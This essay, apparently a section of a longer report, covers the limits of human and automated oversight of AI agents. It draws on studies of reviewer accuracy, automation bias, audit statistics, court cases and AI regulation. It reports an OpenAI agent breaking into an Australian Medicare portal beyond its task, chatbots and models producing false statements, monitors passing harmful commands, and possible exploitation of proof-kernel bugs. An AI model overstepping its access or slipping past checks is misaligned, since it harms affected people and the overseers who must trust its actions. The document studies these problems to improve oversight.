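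If testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the monitor seem to have looked harmless to people too. The formula for false agreement gives an error correlation of only 0.09, but the maximum possible was 0.14, because the testers missed so much that there was little room for extra overlap. The testers didn't know what auto mode had decided. A reviewer who knows that a monitor has already approved a command might pay even less attention.

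### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of its plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. The 3% rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would reject few of them. The 39% rate doesn't show that users are good at finding faulty plans either, since many users may reject a plan because they want something different. But those users have at least read the plan and compared it with what they had in mind.

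A plan arrives before the agent has done the work, so rejecting it wastes little, and it concerns something the user knows better than the agent does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file edits give users the most information. The most common prompts show only a raw command on a single line, which may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Missing or poorly informed user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports examined in that paper. Users had let actions run without a prompt in 80 of them, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with a few reports involving both.

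Many people stop reading such prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used agents said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Attention seems to fall as people gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to supervise an agent less as they came to trust it. One said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

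If the dental company's engineer had read "merge records that share a surname and phone number", they might have realized that a mother and son could share both. Nothing in the command that launched the script would have suggested this. Still, someone who approves a good plan hasn't checked whether the agent carried it out correctly.

### Reviewing work that looks finished

A sensible-looking plan can make a reviewer less careful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, the agent worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of the people noticed.

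In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. The researchers then built an interface around that list. In the third study, it helped people find errors faster, but overall accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display). When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. These figures are rough because there were 12 participants, but the higher confidence in wrong answers is worrying for interface designers.

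In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where reviews fail. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the visible checks, but the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

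In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. But they examined a risk relevant to the task in only 40 cases, this produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and they recognised the defect in only 30. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. After 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

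People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the difference is presumably repair time, so these averages don't prove that longer reviews find more defects. Skill also seemed to matter, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result is based on only six people.

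### What better information can do

A reviewer can't judge some actions from an ordinary permission prompt. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and later asks for permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the prompt gives no sign of a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information people need to catch cases like this. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

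| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

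Reviewers with more information were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also somewhat stricter. On the score used earlier for monitors (bad cases rejected minus good ones rejected), they went from 0.37 with the short description to 0.62 with the stated consequence. The last display's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each display. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious, yet they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones with the best display.

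People without technical training can do much better than Anthropic's testers in the right conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of these 7. The conditions were favorable because the actions were described in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task.

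For a second group, a model handled 8 of the actions automatically and sent people the other 10, which included all 7 that were out of bounds. They approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything, so filtering out safe actions didn't make people more selective. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand but mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), and then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about.

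Some of those approvals were not really mistakes. Adding $12 of travel insurance went beyond the task, but a user is entitled to approve it. The engineer at the dental company had no comparable right to decide what should happen to the patients' records.

### Automation bias and laws that require a human

Researchers studied this kind of failure long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews earlier studies in which neither training nor instructions to verify the system eliminated the bias. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. London police using live facial recognition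 judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

People can also disagree with an algorithm in the wrong cases, so a reviewer who often disagrees is not necessarily a good one. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found that the judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

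Green examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Green objects that the other documents assume people can correct the algorithm, when most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. The documents therefore make it easier to adopt a faulty system without fixing its faults.

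These policies also shift blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two of them. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

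Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, whereas a code reviewer can run the code. A person who catches 5% of the remaining errors is better than nobody if everything else stays the same, but a manager who believes that a person checks every release may see no need to keep backups for longer. Green accepts that better designs might help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Before reading the script, a code reviewer could similarly list a few pairs of records that must not be merged.

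### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish objects to treating the operators' mistakes as the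 whole explanation.

The same pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off because Uber's own system was driving. A safety driver, who may have been looking at a phone, did not brake in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver's job was to watch a car that usually drove itself and take over in an instant, which people do badly.

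Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and months of inquiries had already assigned responsibility to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when the operator's part is easier to see than the design decisions.

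The dental company's review would be empty if it asked its engineer to approve 60 changes a day. The clinics would have a named person to complain to, and the log would show that the engineer approved the script that caused the damage. But the engineer would have had no time to examine the script and no authority to extend the backups, so the company would have someone to blame without any better means of preventing a repeat.

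### Conditions for a review that counts

A reviewer needs enough time to work out what could be wrong and test it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took about 11 minutes when they fixed a defect. In an hour a day, an engineer could spend that long on each of five or six changes, or 33 seconds on each of about 110 commands.

The reviewer has to see what the user allowed and what the action would do to real data. For the dental script, a list of merged records with different birth dates would have been far more useful than a message that the tests had passed. The reviewer also needs enough skill to understand why the different birth dates matter, or the list won't help.

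The reviewer must also have few enough cases to check. In the earlier example, the monitor receives 100,000 actions and approves about 99,500, of which 17 are harmful. At 16 seconds each, a person would need about 440 hours to review the approvals, and at a 5% catch rate would stop about one harmful action. Reducing the number of prompts is necessary here, but Yan's results suggest that it isn't enough.

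A reviewer who is formally allowed to refuse may still lack real authority to do so. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written defence and delays a release, reviewers can see fairly clearly that the company wants them to approve. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's consent before staff can override an algorithm, which may prevent careless overrides but also discourages justified ones. Even reviewers with real authority won't use it if they don't notice anything wrong, as when TeamBench's human verifiers approved every team submission.

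Finally, the reviewer should face some consequence for careless approval. This condition has the least evidence behind it, because none of these studies varied what reviewers stood to lose. It is also the only one that can do harm if it is met without the others. A person who faces consequences but lacks the time, information or authority to do the job is in a moral crumple zone, so a company should meet the other conditions first.

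A company can test its reviews by planting faults, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers catch. Counting how often reviewers refuse to approve something is a worse test, although some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight.

### Auditing a random sample

A company that can't review every approval can still review a random sample properly. Suppose a monitor approves 100,000 actions a month and the company can afford 50 hours of an expert's time. The expert would have 1.8 seconds per approval to review them all, or ten minutes per approval to review a random sample of 300.

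If a fraction e of all approvals are wrong, the probability that a random sample of n contains no wrong ones is:

(1 − e)^n

If 1% of the approvals were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. So if the auditor finds no errors in 300, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of n approvals, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. One error in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%. The total number of approvals hardly affects these limits, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for a million approvals as for 100,000.

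| Sample with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong approvals that could remain among 100,000 | Auditor's time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

Auditing meets several of the conditions for real review because the auditor has time, can ask for any information, and isn't holding up anyone's work. A bad result also reflects on the monitor, so whoever chose the monitor rightly has to explain it, rather than whoever was reviewing that day.

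However, a small audit is unlikely to catch rare harmful actions. If there were 17 among about 99,500 approvals, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 95% of the time. The company can improve its chances by sampling risky actions more heavily. If 2,000 of the approved actions deleted data, a random sample of 300 would include only about six of them. If the company instead drew all 300 from the deletions and found no errors, it could put an upper bound of about 1%, or 20 deletions, on the error rate among them, but it would learn nothing about the other approvals.

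The limit of about 1% also holds only if the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only a share d of them, the limit becomes about 1% divided by d. It would be about 2.5% for an auditor who caught 39% of errors, the rate at which the Python programmers fixed hidden defects, and about 7% for one who caught 13.6%, the rate that Anthropic's testers managed. The company can estimate d by adding known errors to the sample, but these will include only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. An auditor who also took a shared surname and phone number to mean a duplicate would pass the dental script every time.

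An audit of approvals also leaves out actions that never reached the monitor, and its result may no longer hold once the company changes the monitor or the generator. It can't prevent the errors it finds, either. The dental company would have had to audit the script within seven days, while the backups still existed, and the sample would have included that script only by chance.

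## Courts, auditors and expert panels as the endpoint

A company that audits its own pipeline still answers only to itself, so the clinics need an outside body that can hold it accountable. A court, a regulator or a parliament can do this without reading 100,000 approvals. It can decide who bears the loss, compel an explanation, order a remedy or change the rules. Responsibility for the deleted records stays with the company, which can no longer choose whether to answer for them.

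A court hearing the dental case would need to know that the records were gone, that the company's release process had let the script run, and what the company had promised its customers. It could rule without determining why the reviewing model missed the problem with surnames.

### A chatbot's promise of a refund

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied for a refund within a week, and argued with the airline by email for months. A representative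 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides never agreed on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

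The tribunal needed only a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. It never examined the chatbot, and Air Canada did not explain how it worked. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. The same rule could help the dental clinics, because a company that withheld the only logs of its pipeline would risk losing the case.

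Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, so its influence on other cases is limited. The claim also depended on negligence, and Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had a second model check every reply could argue that this was reasonable care, and the checker's false acceptance rate would then be evidence for or against that argument.

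### Fabricated quotations in a legal brief

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, the lawyer Amir Mostafavi wrote first drafts of two appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist.

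*Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, by Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, identifies the checking models as Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon writes that the models amplified each other's fabrications and concludes that AI cannot verify AI. The opinion doesn't fully support these claims. It names all four products as sources that Mostafavi relied on, but doesn't specify what he asked them to check, whether they could look up the cases, or how many other fabrications they caught. It does establish that 21 false quotations got past every check he used. The court found them by opening the cited cases, without any alert from the opposing lawyers.

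Mostafavi said he hadn't known that AI could invent legal sources. The court accepted that he had not meant to deceive it, but still ordered him to pay $10,000 to the court and give his client a copy of the opinion. It also sent a copy to the State Bar, which regulates lawyers in California. The court could have dismissed the appeal, but it considered the client's arguments because nothing suggested that she knew about the fabrications. It rejected those arguments on their merits. The other side received no part of the sanction, partly because it had not raised the problem.

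The judges objected that Mostafavi had delegated a duty he could not delegate, though they saw nothing inherently wrong with lawyers using AI. They published the opinion as a warning that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation. In November 2025, another division of the California Court of Appeal (2025) cited *Noland* in ruling that a different lawyer had not shown why it should not sanction him for relying on fabricated authority. He had filed the petition in May 2024, before *Noland*, so the case does not show whether the rule deters anyone. The *Noland* opinion cites similar sanctions from 2023 onwards and quotes a federal court as saying that the number of filings with fabricated authority continued to rise. More lawyers were also using AI, so nobody can say how many such filings there would have been without the sanctions.

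### An agent in a government portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

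Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent, an internal model, lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. People can't read that many runs, so software presumably did most of the searching. In that sense an automated check worked, though it came up to 54 days late. People were responsible for the next delay, of at least 29 days, before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later, and word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

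OpenAI apologised on 28 September. It wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it intended to "take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop practical ways to identify and disclose such incidents. Such help may be useful, but under Bovens's definition an actor can't make itself accountable on terms it has chosen. The hearing on 6 October came closer to meeting that definition, because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. According to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, Kwon acknowledged that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner and promised to report incidents immediately. Des Viranna, a consultant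 quoted there, fairly objected that the commitments came only after the event and "only when a parliament asked for them", which is also a reason to hold parliamentary inquiries.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. One recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A criminal case under such a law could depend on how good the company's checkers were.

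None of this was law yet. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Some Australian experts had called for a prosecution. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The government kept the full review secret, so the public can't judge whether the 18 recommendations address what went wrong.

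| Case | Who answered | To whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | The airline | A small-claims tribunal, on a customer's complaint | $812.02 paid to the customer |
| The fabricated quotations | The lawyer who filed the briefs | An appeal court | $10,000 paid to the court, and a published rule for other lawyers |
| The Medicare portal | OpenAI, through a senior executive | A parliamentary committee and the government | An apology, promised safeguards and proposals for new laws |

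In all three cases, the institution found a person or company to question without determining what had happened inside a model. The consequence was least definite for the largest company, mainly because the tribunal and the court applied existing duties, while Australia was still deciding what duty an AI developer owes.

### What the rules require when the checker is a model

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people for credit. Suppose a company ranks applicants with one model and checks the rankings with a second. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign this oversight to people who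 have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and notify others if it finds a serious risk. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

The second model can help with all of this, but it can't be the overseer, because the Act requires a natural person. The overseer doesn't generally have to look at every ranking. The main exception is remote identification by face or other biometric features, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, so Green's criticism of earlier oversight policies partly applies to it. A company could appoint a trained person with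 real authority who still misses most of what the checker misses.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies planning around the later dates should confirm them in the amended text of the Act.

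These duties probably wouldn't apply to the dental pipeline, because removing duplicates from appointment software isn't on the high-risk list. If the clinics were in the EU, data protection law would matter more, because it treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The company would have to tell the clinics without undue delay, and the clinics would normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put patients at risk. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare incident after documenting it.

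The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, including software and AI, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so it would not be enough for a manufacturer to show that a second model had checked the output, an argument that might have helped Air Canada. Manufacturers keep some defences, including in most cases that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

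The directive also sets a general rule similar to the tribunal's adverse inference. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A company with a chain of model checkers therefore has good reason to keep records of each checker's inputs and outputs.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for some kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The clinics could not use it to recover anything for their records. A patient could claim against the software company if the deleted record contained an allergy warning and a dentist then gave the patient the wrong drug. The vendor of the reviewing model would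 be harder to claim against, since a tool used only during development is probably not a component of the finished product.

Singapore has gone further in writing rules specifically for agents, although they are voluntary. In January 2026, its media and technology regulator published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises companies to limit what agents can do before deploying them, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and tell users what they are responsible for. Companies should define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting data, and should check whether this oversight keeps working over time. Under this framework, the dental company could have kept its model reviewer, but it would have had to stop the script before the deletion and ask a person.

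| Rule | What a company with a model checker still has to do | Would it have helped in the dental case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assign competent people with authority to oversee high-risk uses | Probably not, because the use isn't high-risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate individuals for harm from a defect, even if the checker approved the product | Only for a patient who suffered a covered harm |
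| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Have a person approve actions that are hard to reverse | Yes, if the person noticed the problem |

### An outside auditor's opinion

Courts usually act after harm has happened, but an auditor can examine a company's checks beforehand. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend). METR's reviewers judged that claim and the evidence for it, so they didn't need to inspect each action the models had taken.

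METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR's reason for agreeing is the most useful part of its assessment, because limited capability becomes a weaker reason with every better model. If Anthropic released a much more capable model with the same safeguards, METR's agreement about July would be weak evidence about the new model's risk.

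METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving auditors private access, but outsiders then have to take METR's word for what the examples contained.

An auditor of this kind answers for its opinion but not for the risk. METR could lose its reputation if it vouched for something false, but it can't fine Anthropic, stop a release or compensate anyone. Expert panels, such as the five outsiders who accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory in November, are in much the same position. Somebody with more power, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, has to act on what auditors and panels find.

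### When auditors depend on the company, or use its models

An auditor who needs a company's permission to see anything has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay the auditor. The reason is stronger if the company also chooses and pays the auditor. METR's published criticism shows that an auditor can be frank without legal powers, but not what happens when a company declines to invite a critical auditor back.

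The best evidence that this problem is serious, and that governments can reduce it, comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

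A regulator could do the same for model checkers by assigning the auditors, paying them from a levy on AI companies, and having a second team re-examine some of the approvals. Measuring a checker's false acceptances is harder than measuring smoke, because the second team must itself know the right answer. Even so, the experiment is some evidence that accountability can prevent harm as well as assign blame, at least when the people held accountable can control the outcome.

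Auditors may also use the same models as the companies they audit. An audit firm is unlikely to have people read 99,500 approvals, so it might have a leading model search them for mistakes. If 17 of the approvals were harmful and the auditor's model caught 40% of the monitor's mistakes, it would flag about 7 and miss 10, even if the firm had no financial ties to the company. Hossain and colleagues' figures imply roughly that 40% rate for two strong judges.

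The judges in *Noland* avoided this problem by looking up the cited cases. An auditor of code could similarly restore a copy of the database and compare the records before and after a change, or phone some affected customers. The auditor could still use models to decide where to look first, but should say which models it used, test them on planted faults, and have people check a random sample of what the models passed, so that its conclusion doesn't depend only on one model agreeing with another.

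### Insurance

An insurer can also act as an outside check, because it loses money if it misjudges a company's pipeline. Before it offers cover, it can ask for error rates, require longer backups, or refuse to cover deletions that no person approved. This gives it a power over the rules that an auditor lacks, and it doesn't have to inspect each output. The insurer would pay the clinics, but it wouldn't have to explain to them why the script ran.

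A company's insurance cover depends on the wording of its policy. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that stop general business liability policies from covering harm arising from generative AI. A company whose insurer adds such a clause may wrongly think it is insured against its AI agents' mistakes.

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy that insurers at Lloyd's of London offered through a start-up called Armilla, which would pay if a model performed worse than it had at the beginning. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This makes sense for the insurer, which can measure the starting point. But the policy covers only deterioration, and many of the failures that matter here are present from the first day. If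 a reviewing model had always accepted scripts that merge relatives' records, it would not have got worse when it accepted one for the dental company, so a policy of this kind might pay nothing.

### Professional sign-off

Unlike a model, a licensed professional who signs work risks their livelihood. Mostafavi's signature did not keep the false quotations out of the brief, but it made clear who had to explain them. Holding him responsible was also fair, because he could have opened the cases behind 23 quotations in about four hours, at ten minutes each, and he was free to delay filing until he had. An engineer who has to approve 60 changes a day does not have that freedom, and their signature would mostly create a moral crumple zone.

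Sign-off could still work for pipelines if the person signed for something they could examine. Instead of approving each change, a senior engineer could certify once a quarter that the company had tested its checker on planted faults, that the measured false acceptance rate was below a stated limit, and that every deletion could be undone for 90 days. Verifying those statements properly would take days, which is feasible four times a year. If one was false, a court or a customer could ask the engineer how they had checked it.

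Most software engineers have no licence to lose, and no equivalent of the State Bar receives a copy of the judgment. Companies can partly make up for this by making someone senior accountable. The Australian government's guidance *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks from their own use of AI. An executive can extend the backup period or switch off automatic release, which the engineer at the dental company could not do. But dismissal by an employer is a weaker safeguard than discipline by a professional body, because the employer may have wanted the risk taken.

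### Harm that no payment repairs

Moffatt waited 15 months for $812.02, which made up for nearly all of the loss. The dental patients are worse off, because nobody can restore their records even if a court makes the company pay. Liability may still influence a company before any harm occurs if it expects to pay and has the money, but for very large harms both conditions may fail. METR's review concerned catastrophic harm, and a lawsuit after such harm would be of little use.

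Liability therefore comes too late for some harms, and for those an institution has to set rules that apply before anything goes wrong. A regulator can penalise a company for having no backups even if it has never lost a record. Australia's proposed penalties for refusing independent checks would work this way, while its suggested "failure to prevent" offence would apply only after a model had engaged in harmful conduct.

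Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions helps less than it seems to, because reviewers often approve things they should have stopped. Making the action reversible would often be better. If the law or an insurer had required the dental company to keep deleted records for 90 days, the company would have restored the database when the clinics complained on the ninth day, and any dispute would probably have been over a small refund.

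## When an automated check can be the last one

Some automated checks are good enough that a human reviewer would add almost nothing. The clearest example is a formal proof checker, a program that determines whether the conclusion of a mathematical proof follows from its assumptions. AI systems now write proofs too long for anyone to read in full, and mathematicians depend on these programs to check them.

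### How a proof checker works

In Lean, a widely used system of this kind, a person or a model writes a theorem's statement and its proof as computer code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel. For example, a step might derive a claim B from a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A. The kernel rejects the proof if the two versions of A don't match. It checks every other step against a short list of rules. A separate command lists the axioms (claims assumed without proof) that the argument uses, so a reader can see whether the conclusion was simply assumed.

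A model judge may accept a false step because it looks plausible, which is also why the generator wrote it. The kernel applies the same rules however plausible a step looks, and it never reads the generator's explanations. Its errors come from programming bugs, so they should have almost no correlation with the generator's mathematical mistakes unless the generator finds a bug and writes a proof that exploits it.

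In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

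The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. This is good evidence for using two kernels, although people found these bugs by searching for them, not because a serious proof had relied on one. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

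Lean now comes with four extra kernels. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), one of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof of its consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Bugs could remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so the developers also supply a version in another programming language.

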